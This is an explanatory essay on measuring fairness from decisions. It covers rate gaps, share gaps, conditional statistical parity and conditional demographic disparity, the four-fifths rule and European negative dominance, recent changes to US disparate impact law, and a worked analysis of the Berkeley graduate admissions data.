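# Conditional statistical parity and demographic disparity: measuring fairness from decisions, and what the measures miss

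## Decisions, outcomes and what people deserve

Demographic disparity is a difference between groups in how often they receive a decision, such as a loan, a university place or detention before trial. If a bank lends to 60 of every 100 men who apply and 40 of every 100 women, one can measure the disparity as the gap between those rates or as the gap between women's share of the refusals and their share of the loans. Conditional statistical parity requires that groups receive a decision at equal rates among people who are alike in factors that may properly justify different treatment. For example, it compares women and men who have never missed a payment, rather than all applicants.

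Computer scientists, statisticians and lawyers all use these ideas, for decisions by people as well as by software. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, applied them to judges' decisions to detain or release defendants awaiting trial. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, proposed a related statistic as standard evidence in European discrimination cases, and left judges to interpret that evidence. The comparisons need little data. They measure how often a group gets loans, for example, but people who call a decision unfair often mean instead that somebody did not get what she deserved.

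### Three applicants at one bank

Suppose a bank lends to small shopkeepers. It uses a formula to estimate, from facts about each applicant, the probability that they will repay, and it lends to anyone who scores 0.70 or more. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) describes prediction-based decisions in general as having the same two parts, a score that estimates the probability of some outcome and a rule that turns the score into a decision.

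| Applicant | Prediction | Decision | Outcome | Deserved the loan, going by past conduct with money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 0.65 | Refused | Would have repaid | Yes |
| Oskar | 0.80 | Granted | Repaid, out of a surprise inheritance | No |
| Priya | 0.90 | Granted | Defaulted after a flood ruined the shop | Yes |

The *decision*, D, is what the bank did, with D = 1 for a loan (the favourable decision) and D = 0 for a refusal.

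The *prediction* is the score. It describes Nadia only as one of the applicants who share that score, about 65 in 100 of whom repay if the formula is sound. Nadia can be one of those 65 without the formula being wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry gives a similar example about crime, in which a score of 0.7 may be accurate if seven in ten of the people who receive it reoffend, even though a particular person with that score does not.

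The *outcome*, Y, is what the decision should track, in this case repayment (Y = 1) or default (Y = 0). The bank learned Oskar's and Priya's outcomes after it decided, but it will never learn Nadia's, because she has no loan to repay. Mitchell and colleagues call this problem by its usual name, "selective labels". It also arises in court, where nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released.

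*Desert* is what a person ought to receive because of something about that person. The last column of the table assumes that people deserve credit because of their past conduct with money, a judgement that bank records can't establish. Oskar left several debts unpaid and then got lucky, while Priya did everything right and had a flood. Judging desert by outcomes would give the wrong answer for both of them, and judging it by decisions would give the wrong answer for Nadia and Oskar.

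Notation varies from paper to paper. *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (Zhang, Ying and Miao, 2026) uses Y for the decision a person received and Y* for the one the person deserved. Corbett-Davies and colleagues code detention as 1, so 1 is the unfavorable decision in their formulas.

### Desert and its neighbours

The philosopher Joel Feinberg's essay *Justice and Personal Desert* (1970) is still the usual starting point for analysing what it is to deserve something. Desert links a person, a treatment, and a fact about the person that makes the treatment fitting. The formula in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy is "S deserves M in virtue of B", where B is the desert basis. Feinberg held that the basis must be "some possessed characteristic or prior activity" of the person, as Grant Babcock recounts in an essay for Libertarianism.org, and that nobody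 can list the bases in the abstract, because they vary with the treatment. For example, good coursework is a basis for a high grade, and an injury caused by a negligent employer is a basis for compensation. A claim such as "Nadia deserved better" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies what she deserved and on what basis.

Not every fact about a person can be a basis for what they deserve. Punishing an innocent man might have good consequences, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* entry observes, hardly anyone would say that he deserves punishment for that reason. Some philosophers explain this by requiring that people be responsible for whatever makes them deserving. That requirement has trouble with diners poisoned by a careless restaurant, who surely deserve compensation for something they did not bring about. The dispute bears on lending because income and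 savings depend a good deal on luck. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) lists among the standard objections to desert as a principle of justice that reasonable bases for desert are hard to find when nobody can separate luck from other factors.

Desert is easy to confuse with entitlement. A person is *entitled* to something when they meet the terms of a rule in force that grants it. Feinberg's example, in Babcock's account, is an American presidential election. The candidate who deserves to win is intelligent, honest and fair-minded, with a programme that is good for the country, but whoever wins a majority of the electoral votes is entitled to the office. At the bank, Oskar was entitled to a loan under the 0.70 rule and Nadia was not. An auditor who checks only whether the staff followed the rule will find no error in either case, but will not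 learn whether the rule picks out deserving people.

Need is another reason for giving people things. In *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that two people may have the same claim on an opportunity because they are equally needy, and not only because they are equally able. People dispute where need stops and desert begins. An employee might work hard, be loyal to the firm and have a sick family to support. Most of us would agree that this person deserves a raise, but might well disagree about whether the reason is the hard work or the sick family. An assessor can count need as a basis for credit, but should say so openly, because it changes which applicants are the deserving ones.

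Confusing desert with *expected future behaviour* does the most damage in practice, because future behaviour is what the bank's score estimates. Many philosophers accept what the Stanford entry on desert calls the Temporality Principle: a person cannot deserve something now because of a property they will acquire only later. That is why it seems wrong to punish a man today for a crime he will commit next year. But one could reply that the man already has the property of being someone who will commit a crime, and philosophers still argue over proposed counterexamples to the principle. Even so, it would be odd to say that Nadia deserved to be refused because of a future default, and odder still when she was never going to default.

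Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan make the same distinction, between *merit* and desert. They define a person's merit as the qualities that would help an institution reach its goals, whatever those are. Desert depends on how the person has performed on the dimensions that a decision maker ought to assess. In their example, an employer who wants staff to stay without interruption might rank women who plan to have children lower, which would serve the employer's goal. But if the women have prepared for the job as well as everyone else, they deserve the same consideration.

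Merit and desert are hard to keep apart. Zhang and colleagues define a "desert decision" as one that accords with a person's actions, efforts or abilities. Their example is a bank that scores applicants on income, debt relative to income, and number of overdue payments, because all three are associated with default. Overdue payments are conduct, but income may come from effort or from a wealthy relative, and the bank counts it either way because it helps predict default. In the textbook's terms, this looks closer to merit than to desert. Merit may be the right standard for a bank, but the argument for it has to rest on the purpose of loans rather than on the word "desert".

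Feinberg thought that a person's deserving something is always a reason to give it to them, but not always a conclusive one. The fastest runner in a race may deserve the trophy but pull a muscle and lose, and justice still requires that it go to whoever crossed the line first.

### From persons to groups

Nadia could make two different complaints. She could say that someone with her record should have been given the loan, which would be a complaint even if she were the bank's only applicant. Or she could say that the bank treats women worse than men. In later work discussed in the Stanford entry on algorithmic fairness, Feinberg divided justice into cases where what a person is due depends on that person alone and cases where it depends on how others fare. Demographic disparity and conditional statistical parity concern the second, comparative kind of complaint.

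A *group*, written A, is a class of people who share a protected attribute such as sex or race. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply to the bank, and it lends to 40 of the women and 60 of the men. The *conditional probability* of a loan, given that the applicant is a woman, is then 40 out of 100, or 0.40. The notation is P(D = 1 | A = woman), where the bar means "given that". The probability is the fraction of the people described after the bar who also fit the description before it.

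A *base rate* is the share of a group that has the outcome, regardless of what anyone decided about its members. Suppose 70 of the 100 women and 75 of the 100 men would repay a loan if they got one. The base rates of repayment are then 0.70 and 0.75. Each group also has a base rate of deserving applicants, which may be quite different. The bank cannot get either kind of base rate directly from its books. If 36 of the 40 women who got loans repaid, the books show a repayment rate of 0.90, but only for women the bank chose for their high scores.

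The same figures show why it matters which description comes after the bar. The probability that a woman repays, given that she got a loan, is 36 out of 40, or 0.90. The probability that a woman got a loan, given that she would repay, is 36 out of 70, or about 0.51. Both numbers are correct, so a bank could quote the first while its critics quote the second.

A *legitimate factor*, written L, is a characteristic that may justify different decisions. Corbett-Davies and colleagues use the example of a defendant's number of prior convictions; for the bank, it might be the number of missed payments. All the people with the same values of the legitimate factors form a *stratum*, so applicants with no missed payments make up one stratum and applicants with two make up another. Corbett-Davies and colleagues put "legitimate" in quotation marks, with good reason. The bank can use statistics to find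 out whether missed payments predict default, or whether they are more common in one group, but whether they should count is a moral question, and sometimes a legal one.

### Measures that need no outcomes

The bank's file usually has columns for each applicant's group, the decision and several facts from the application form. A measure uses only observed decisions if it can be calculated from these columns alone. Two banks with identical entries in those columns therefore get the same figure, even if everyone one bank refused would have repaid and everyone the other refused would have defaulted.

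Ignoring outcomes is a defect for some purposes, but Mitchell and colleagues collect reasons to accept it. Decisions are on record, while outcomes may be missing for everyone who got the unfavourable decision. A court can publish its detention rates by race, but not the detention rate among people who would have stayed out of trouble if released. Recorded outcomes may also be measured less accurately for one group than another. Police records show re-arrests rather than crimes, so a group that the police watch more closely will look more criminal in the data. Credit records that cover only banks will miss debts that immigrants repaid to informal lenders.

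Other reasons for measuring fairness from decisions would remain even if the outcome data were perfect. Release is better for a defendant than detention, regardless of what he or she would do next, so the way a court distributes release among groups is of interest in itself. (This reasoning fits loans less well, since a loan that the borrower cannot repay may leave the borrower worse off.) Even an accurately measured difference in outcomes between groups may have an unjust cause, and one might not want decisions to reproduce it. Missing outcome data, by contrast, is a reason to rely on decisions only until the data becomes available.

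In some settings, though, no later event could show whether a decision was correct. Mitchell and colleagues mention the temptation to let future grades stand in for all the aims of higher education, but a university that cares about anything besides grades will not accept them as proof that it admitted the right people. In *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) say that the choice of measure should depend partly on whether there is a "ground truth", a correct answer against which to check each decision. Where there is none, a comparison of decisions may be the only statistical comparison available.

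Somebody who has such a file and wants to know whether the decisions were fair has several questions to work through, in roughly this order:

1. How large is the gap between whole groups, and who is in the file to begin with? People whom the bank put off before they applied will not appear in it.
2. How much of the gap remains among people with the same relevant record?
3. Which factors belong in that record? A badly chosen factor can make a real injustice disappear from the figures.
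4. Are the records good enough, and are there enough of them, to support the estimates?
5. What do the figures imply, if anything, about whether people got what they deserved?
6. If there are outcomes to consult, do they warrant the differences that remain?
7. Should the decision maker force the rates to be equal, given what that does to the accuracy of its predictions, and is this a case in which morality calls for it?

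## Measuring the gap between whole groups

The first thing to do with a file of decisions is to count. A decision maker achieves *statistical parity* when every group receives the favourable decision at the same rate. In symbols:

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give an invented example that meets the condition. A bank preselects mortgage applications for closer inspection. It picks 600 of the 2,000 from young workers and 1,800 of the 6,000 from experienced workers, a rate of 30% for each group. Applications from young workers therefore make up a quarter of those the bank picked (600 of 2,400) and a quarter of those it set aside (1,400 of 5,600), matching their share of all applications. Checking this doesn't require knowing who would have repaid, which is why, according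 to Bargh and colleagues, so many legal and professional frameworks have adopted the measure.

Real files seldom come out so evenly, and there are three common ways to report the departure from parity.

### Rate gap, ratio and share gap

Take again the bank that lends to 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men.

- The *rate gap* is one group's rate of favourable decisions minus another's. Here it is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points.
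- The *ratio of rates* is one rate divided by the other, 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.67.
- The *share gap* is a group's share of the people refused minus its share of the people accepted. Women received 60 of the 100 refusals and 40 of the 100 loans, so their share gap is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20.

The rate gap and the share gap agree here only by coincidence. Writers use the name "demographic disparity" for both. *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy* (Xue and Yu, 2026) defines it as the rate gap. So does *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), which calls the ratio of the rates "disparate impact", after a doctrine in American law. Wachter and colleagues instead say that a group suffers demographic disparity when it makes up a larger share of the people who lose by a decision than of the people who gain by it. A reader who sees that a lender has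 "a demographic disparity of 0.04" can't tell whether that is small without knowing which gap it is.

The ratio changes when one counts refusals instead of acceptances. In *Seymour-Smith*, which the European Court of Justice decided in 1999, the contested British rule let employees claim for unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. Wachter and colleagues quote figures before the Court showing that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women in the workforce could meet this requirement. Women therefore qualified at 0.89 times the men's rate, which sounds nearly equal. But 31.1% of women failed to qualify, compared with 22.6% of men, so women were 1.38 times as likely to go without protection. The rate gap is 8.5 points either way, and only its sign changes. The share gap also changes only in sign.

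The problem gets worse when rates are close to 0% or 100%. If a school admits 99% of one group and 98% of another, the ratio of admission rates is 0.99 and the ratio of rejection rates is 2. When the favourable decision is rare, the ratio of acceptance rates becomes unstable instead. Ramineni and colleagues warn that small shifts in the underlying probabilities can change a ratio a lot, and in their simulations they excluded every scenario in which the ratio exceeded 5.

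### From rates to shares

A little algebra connects the rate gap with the share gap. Let group a make up a share p of the applicants, and let group b be everybody else. Their acceptance rates are r_a and r_b. The overall acceptance rate is then

r = p·r_a + (1 − p)·r_b

Accepted members of group a are a fraction p·r_a of all applicants, and accepted people of any kind are a fraction r, so group a's share of the accepted is p·r_a / r. By the same reasoning its share of the refused is p(1 − r_a) / (1 − r). Subtracting one from the other gives

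share gap = p(1 − r_a)/(1 − r) − p·r_a/r = p(r − r_a) / (r(1 − r))

Group a's distance from the overall rate, r − r_a, equals (1 − p)(r_b − r_a). Hence

**share gap = p(1 − p)(r_b − r_a) / (r(1 − r))**

If both groups apply, and the bank accepts some people and refuses others, everything in this expression except r_b − r_a is positive. The share gap is therefore zero exactly when the rates are equal, and positive exactly when group a has the lower rate. So Xue and Yu's definition and Wachter and colleagues' definition give the same result on whether there is a disparity and which group it disadvantages.

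The measures can give very different sizes for the gap. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and the bank accepts 20% of group a and 40% of everyone else.

| | Group a is half of the applicants | Group a is 5% of the applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted from group a | 100 of 500 | 10 of 50 |
| Accepted from group b | 200 of 500 | 380 of 950 |
| Rate gap | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Ratio of acceptance rates | 0.50 | 0.50 |
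| Group a's share of the refused | 57.1% | 6.6% |
| Group a's share of the accepted | 33.3% | 2.6% |
| Share gap | 0.24 | 0.04 |

A member of group a has the same chance of a loan in both columns, half that of other applicants. The share gap is six times smaller in the second column only because the group is smaller.

The share gap also depends on r(1 − r), which is largest when the bank accepts half of all applicants and shrinks towards zero when it accepts nearly everyone or nearly no one. With two groups of equal size, acceptance rates of 49% and 51% give a share gap of 0.02, while rates of 1% and 3% give one of about 0.26, although the rate gap is two percentage points in both cases. For rare decisions, the share gap therefore behaves more like a ratio. An auditor can avoid most of this trouble by publishing the number of applicants accepted and refused in each group, so that readers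 can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

Wachter and colleagues point out that an auditor can make the comparison without a separate record of refusals if they know who applied and who was accepted. A group's share of all applicants is a weighted average of its shares of the accepted and the refused, so it must lie between them. If a group makes up 5% of applicants and 2.6% of those accepted, it must make up more than 5% of those refused.

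### Who is in the file

All these figures count only the people who applied. Suppose 100 women would have applied to the bank, but its advertisements put half of them off. Of the 50 who apply anyway, it lends to 30. The acceptance rate for women is then 60%, the same as for men, and every measure above shows parity.

European judges have dealt with this problem without statistics. In *Feryn*, an employer had said publicly that it would not hire immigrants. The Court of Justice found that such an announcement was likely to deter applicants and, according to Wachter and colleagues, did not require proof that anyone had lost a job because of it. Counting applications could not have provided that proof, because the employer had no record of the people who were deterred from applying.

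Even where records are complete, someone has to decide which population to count, and a claimant who picks the wrong territory may lose despite a real gap. The Court has tended to use the population that the contested rule covers. It rejected figures on the sex of part-time workers in Berlin because the rule applied to all of Germany. When a rule covered only civil servants in Bavaria, a national court accepted Bavarian figures.

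### The four-fifths rule

None of the three measures includes a threshold for how large a gap is acceptable. Computer scientists often leave that choice to others. Xue and Yu, for instance, require the rate gap to stay within a tolerance, α, that the user chooses in advance, and their mathematics works for any choice.

In 1978, four US federal bodies, including the Department of Justice and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain what is now called the *four-fifths rule*. Under the rule, enforcement agencies generally take a selection procedure to have an adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group rate. The bank's ratio of 0.67 would fail this test if its loans were jobs. The *Seymour-Smith* ratio of 0.89 would pass, but it would fail if the test compared rates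 of not qualifying, because the men's rate is only 0.73 of the women's.

Because the four-fifths rule fixes a ratio, it allows very different gaps between hiring rates. An employer that hires 90% of male applicants satisfies the rule by hiring 72% of female applicants, even though it rejects women almost three times as often as men (28% against 10%). An employer that hires 5% of male applicants breaks the rule if it hires fewer than 4% of female applicants. A small firm can also break the rule by chance.

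A panel of professionals advising California's fair employment commission set the 80% figure in the early 1970s, without deriving it from a theory of discrimination, and the federal agencies later adopted it. The guidelines also let agencies find an adverse impact in a smaller difference if it is both statistically and practically significant, and American courts have questioned the cut-off since the 1980s. Wachter and colleagues call it a rule of thumb. They also note that it has inspired considerable research on fair algorithms, because a computer can apply it without a judge. Being easy to apply does not show that a ratio of 0.79 is unfair and one of 0.81 is fair.

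### Negative dominance

European courts have no equivalent number. Wachter and colleagues collected the phrases judges use for a gap large enough to matter, such as "considerably more", "far more" and "almost exclusively women". When the Court of Justice gives percentages, they usually describe only the people a rule disadvantages. It has found a presumption of discrimination in separate cases where women were 80%, 87%, 87.9% and 89% of those affected. An Advocate General, one of the Court's legal advisers, thought 60% would probably be quite insufficient. On that view, the women who received 60 of the bank's 100 refusals would probably have no case based on the numbers alone.

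Looking only at the people who lose out under a rule ignores those who benefit. In *Seymour-Smith*, the Court said the best approach was to compare, for men and for women, both the proportion who could satisfy a rule and the proportion who could not. It has not always done so. In *Bilka*, a company that excluded part-time staff from its pension scheme reported that women were 72% of its workforce and received 81.3% of the pensions, but the Court considered only the people the scheme left out.

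Wachter and colleagues give the name *negative dominance* to the test implicit in much of this case law. A group suffers negative dominance when it makes up more than half of the people disadvantaged and less than half of the people advantaged:

share of the refused > 50% > share of the accepted

Demographic disparity, in this sense, requires only that a group make up a larger share of the people refused than of the people accepted. For a group that is exactly half of the population, the two tests give the same answer, because 50% always lies between those two shares. Many of the precedent-setting European cases were about women, who were roughly half of the people concerned, so judges had little chance to notice the difference. In the United States, where the law developed around race, the flaw in such a test would have been obvious much sooner.

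Two imaginary companies, each with 110 employees, show the flaw in the negative dominance test. Company A has 55 women and 55 men, and it makes a decision that harms all the women. Under both demographic parity and negative dominance, it must also harm all 55 men before the decision no longer looks discriminatory. Company B has 100 white and 10 black employees, and it makes a decision that harms all the black employees. To satisfy demographic parity, it must also harm all 100 white employees. To avoid a finding of negative dominance, it need harm only ten of them, because black employees are then no more than half of the 20 people harmed. It passes this test even though it has harmed every black employee and only 10% of the white employees.

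Wachter and colleagues rightly conclude that negative dominance gives minorities less protection because they are minorities. A group can be the majority of the refused only if total refusals are fewer than twice the group's number of applicants. If a group is 5% of applicants and the bank refuses at least 10% of everyone who applies, the test cannot be met even if the bank refuses every member of the group. Judges have sometimes made allowances for this. Wachter and colleagues report that the European Court of Human Rights has accepted a lower threshold for minorities, as in a case about Roma children in Czech special schools.

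They recommend that courts use demographic disparity instead, and say that it has none of these problems. The formula for the share gap supports this claim only in part. Because p(1 − p) is positive however small p is, a lower acceptance rate always produces a positive gap, even for a small group. But the gap shrinks along with p, so a small group can have a much lower acceptance rate and still show only a small gap.

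In the paper's own example, an employer refuses to hire bearded men, which excludes almost all practising Sikhs. About 37% of British men had facial hair and about 0.8% of the population was Sikh, so Sikhs would be about 2.2% of the men excluded (the paper prints 1.9%) and none of the men still eligible. The share gap has the right sign, whereas the disparity would not have shown up under negative dominance. But the share gap is only 0.022, even though the rule excludes almost the whole group. The rate gap is about 0.64, because nearly two-thirds of other men remain eligible.

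Something similar happens with what Wachter and colleagues call "divide and conquer". A company accused of disadvantaging women might split them into black women, white women, Asian women and so on, until no subgroup is a majority of those who lose. Demographic disparity is supposed to prevent this, and it does if the court looks only at whether each gap is positive or negative. But the gaps get smaller, because the subgroups' share gaps add up to the gap for all women. If the bank's 100 female applicants are split into four groups of 25, each with ten loans, a share gap of 0.20 becomes four gaps of 0.05, even though each group still gets loans at a rate of 40%, compared with 60% for men.

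This matters because Wachter and colleagues want judges to see how large a disparity is, as well as whether one exists. Conditional demographic disparity, the averaged statistic they propose for that purpose, is calculated from share gaps. A judge who came to regard a share gap of 0.05 as trivial would bring back, for small minorities, much of the unfairness that the paper set out to remove. Reporting the rates beside the shares would prevent this.

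### What a gap proves in law

A gap does not by itself establish that anyone broke the law in either Europe or the United States. In European cases, it can create a presumption of indirect discrimination, which the defendant may rebut by justifying the rule. Claimants there don't need statistics, because the Court of Justice has held that they may establish indirect discrimination by any means. The Court found without figures that a preference for applicants with military service would disadvantage women in a country that conscripted only men. Many lawyers prefer that statistics remain optional. One Advocate General feared a "battle of numbers" that the side with the better statisticians would win.

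The American doctrine of *disparate impact* covers practices that are neutral on their face but fall more heavily on one group. Its main home is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law on job discrimination. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, set out how a case proceeds:

1. The plaintiff shows that a practice leads to systematically different results for different groups. For an automated system this usually means a statistical gap.
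2. The employer may answer that the practice is a business necessity, related to an important and legitimate goal.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff must prove that a less discriminatory practice would have served the same goal without undue hardship. A plaintiff who can't do this loses.

The measures in this section belong to step 1. A plaintiff can have a ratio far below four-fifths and still lose at step 3. Cen and colleagues think most people who challenge a large AI model lack the resources for that step, since they would seem to need a rival model of their own.

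### The American retreat since 2025

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability and to remove it from their regulations. An executive order cannot repeal a statute or overrule a court, so Title VII and the decisions that interpret it remained in place.

The broadest attack on disparate impact doctrine came on 9 June 2026, in an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. Knappenberger (2026) reported the opinion for Courthouse News Service in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*. The Office objected that the EEOC's guidelines allow liability for disparate effects alone, regardless of the employer's likely intent, and so pressure employers to make decisions based on race. In its view, the law forbids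 only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The Office would presume that tests and background checks are related to the job, and would accept as a business necessity anything rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. It would also require plaintiffs to prove that the challenged practice alone caused the gap, and to find an alternative that works equally well.

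An employer with a good reason for its practice can win under the three steps above despite a large gap, so "effects alone" describes them poorly. The worry about pressure has more force, because the cheapest way to avoid a lawsuit is never to reach step 1, and an employer can do this by watching the ratio and adjusting its hiring by race until the ratio clears 0.80. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the doctrine in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows argues that the law judges every screening device by the same standard, whether it measures what the job requires, and that this protects qualified people from automated tools whose rejections even the employer cannot explain.

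In July 2026 the Education Department rescinded its disparate impact rule. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported that the department would no longer treat school policies as discriminatory unless the discrimination was intentional. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring rules for the federal civil service, deleted references to the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations effective 31 July, according to the law firm NT Lakis. In August the Federal Trade Commission stopped using disparate impact in discrimination cases. It argued that such cases exceed its authority and in effect require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

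The EEOC planned to rescind the Uniform Guidelines too, and with them the four-fifths rule. Its agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, as the National Law Review reported, though other agencies could keep applying the guidelines in their own way. By October the plan had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Another proposal may matter more for measuring gaps, because no one can compute a rate gap, ratio or share gap without counts by group. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the EEO-1 to EEO-6 reports, in which employers, unions and schools give it figures on their workers or members by race and sex.

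The change has been smaller for private employers than these announcements suggest. The law firm Ogletree Deakins described the EEOC's agenda as a statement of intent that does not change existing law, and DLA Piper's *US federal* bulletin advised employers to keep monitoring their adverse impact. In New York City, Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, as under the four-fifths rule, but the city sets no minimum ratio.

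The Supreme Court may soon decide how much weight courts should give to a comparison of shares. On 19 October 2026 it agreed to hear a suit by parents against the school district of Montgomery County, Maryland, over changes to admissions at four selective middle schools. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) reports that the parents accuse the district of designing the policy to admit more black and Latino pupils at the expense of Asian Americans. The lower courts dismissed the suit because Asian Americans were not underrepresented among the pupils admitted, compared with their share of the applicants. By the arithmetic above, there was therefore no demographic disparity against them.

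The parents reply that this benchmark would let a government set racial targets, hit them, and escape any inquiry into its motives. They are right that the benchmark can miss a loss. Suppose a group is 30% of the applicants, and a new policy cuts its share of the places from 50% to 32%. The group has lost more than a third of its share but is still above parity. Detecting that loss requires comparing the new policy with the old, not just comparing groups under the new policy. Whether the loss was deliberate is a separate question, and the justices will consider whether plaintiffs must show disproportionate harm before a court will hear it. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that their answer could also affect how disparate-impact evidence works in employment cases.

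## Measuring the gap among people with the same relevant record

A bank that lends to 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men may explain the gap by saying that more of the women had missed payments. This explanation cannot be checked from the totals alone. Two imaginary banks, Elm and Oak, both have these totals, but their lending looks very different once applicants are divided by payment record.

| | Women given loans | Men given loans |
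|---|---|---|
| Elm, no missed payments | 28 of 40 (70%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| Elm, some missed payments | 12 of 60 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Oak, no missed payments | 30 of 50 (60%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Oak, some missed payments | 10 of 50 (20%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |

Elm gives women and men with the same record the same chance of a loan. Its overall gap arises because a smaller share of its female applicants than of its male applicants have clean records. Oak's female applicants have records as good as the men's, but Oak lends to women 20 percentage points less often than to men with the same record, whether or not they have missed payments.

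### Equal rates within every stratum

Elm satisfies conditional statistical parity and Oak does not. In symbols, the condition is

P(D = 1 | L = l, A = a) = P(D = 1 | L = l) for every l and every a

The left side is the rate of favourable decisions for group a within stratum l, and the right side is the rate for everyone in that stratum. One stratum with unequal rates breaks the condition. Rates may differ between strata, though, so Elm can lend to 70% of people with clean records and 20% of the rest.

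If no factor counts as legitimate, everyone falls into one stratum and the condition becomes ordinary statistical parity. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that the condition does not constrain the decision maker if every variable counts as legitimate. The variables in their set-up reveal each person's race, so a stratum of people who match on all of them would contain only one racial group, leaving no other group for comparison.

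Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011) introduced the condition to computer science in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*. Researchers were then designing programs that gave men and women equal acceptance rates overall, and Žliobaitė and colleagues objected that this could overcorrect. In a set of American census records, women worked 36.4 hours a week on average and men 42.4. A program that assigned both the same average income would therefore assign men less than women for the same hours. The paper instead required equal acceptance rates at each value of an "explanatory attribute", such as working hours. The law or an expert in the field would have to name this attribute.

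In 2013 the three published a fuller journal article, which Wachter and colleagues credit as the origin of the measure. *Explainable and Non-explainable Discrimination in Classification* (Kamiran and Žliobaitė, 2013) applied the same reasoning to recruitment, with education as the explanatory factor. The 2011 method handled only two groups, but the formula Corbett-Davies and colleagues gave in 2017, under the name conditional statistical parity, allowed any number of groups. They applied it to defendants in Broward County, Florida, and treated only prior convictions as a legitimate factor. Few defendants had any particular high number of convictions, so Corbett-Davies and colleagues used four strata: none, one or two, three or four, and five or more.

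Someone with a file of decisions can check the condition in three steps:

1. Divide the people into strata by the legitimate factors.
2. Compare the groups within each stratum, using the rate gap or the share gap.
3. If there are too many strata to take in at once, combine the gaps into a summary.

Conditional demographic disparity (CDD) is one such summary. It averages the share gaps, giving each stratum a weight equal to its share of all the people in the file:

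**CDD = Σ (n_l / n) × (share gap in stratum l)**

Here n_l is the number of people in stratum l, n is the number in the whole file, and Σ means "add up over all the strata". The share gap is undefined in a stratum where the bank accepted everybody or refused everybody, because one of the two shares would require dividing by zero. The auditor has to leave that stratum out and should report the omission.

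### Graduate admissions at Berkeley

The most famous use of this comparison predates the computer science research. In autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. According to an account that Wachter and colleagues cite, an associate dean feared a lawsuit. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, examined the 12,763 complete applications and calculated that the university had admitted 277 fewer women than it would have if sex had not affected an applicant's chances.

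Faculty in each department made most of the decisions, so Bickel and colleagues looked for the departments responsible. They excluded 16 of the 101 departments because these had no female applicants or had rejected no one. Of the remaining 85, four had a shortfall of women too large to attribute easily to chance, but their combined shortfall was only 26 women. Six other departments had a comparable shortfall of men, 64 in all. No set of departments could account for the overall shortfall of 277 women.

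Statistics teachers now usually use data from the six largest departments, which are known only by letters. The counts below come from the standard version of the data, described in R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley*. A positive gap means that women were admitted at a lower rate than men.

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Rate gap, men minus women (points) | Women's share gap |
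|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 512 of 825 (62%) | 89 of 108 (82%) | −20.3 | −0.091 |
| B | 353 of 560 (63%) | 17 of 25 (68%) | −5.0 | −0.009 |
| C | 120 of 325 (37%) | 202 of 593 (34%) | +2.9 | +0.029 |
| D | 138 of 417 (33%) | 131 of 375 (35%) | −1.8 | −0.020 |
| E | 53 of 191 (28%) | 94 of 393 (24%) | +3.8 | +0.045 |
| F | 22 of 373 (6%) | 24 of 341 (7%) | −1.1 | −0.047 |
| All six | 1,198 of 2,691 (45%) | 557 of 1,835 (30%) | +14.2 | +0.144 |

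Women were 46% of the applicants these departments refused and 32% of those they admitted, so the overall share gap is 0.144. But women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments. Weighting each department's share gap by its number of applicants gives a CDD of about −0.019, a small difference in women's favour.

Wachter and colleagues work through the same example, but their table has 313 men admitted to department B where the standard data have 353. The later version of their paper and a teaching page, Random Services' *Berkeley Admissions Data*, also give 313. Department A rejected 313 men, so somebody may have copied the wrong cell. The error changes the results only slightly, lowering the overall share gap to 0.136 and moving the CDD to −0.020.

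Taken together, the six departments also have a larger gap than the whole university. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, describe them as typical of the campus except that the bias looks worse. Across the whole university, women were 37.5% of those refused and 28.6% of those admitted, a share gap of 0.09.

Nearly all of the apparent favour to women comes from department A, which admitted 89 of the 108 women who applied, a much higher rate than for men. Without that department the CDD is −0.001, so the other five together treated the sexes about equally. This is a more accurate description than saying that Berkeley slightly favoured women.

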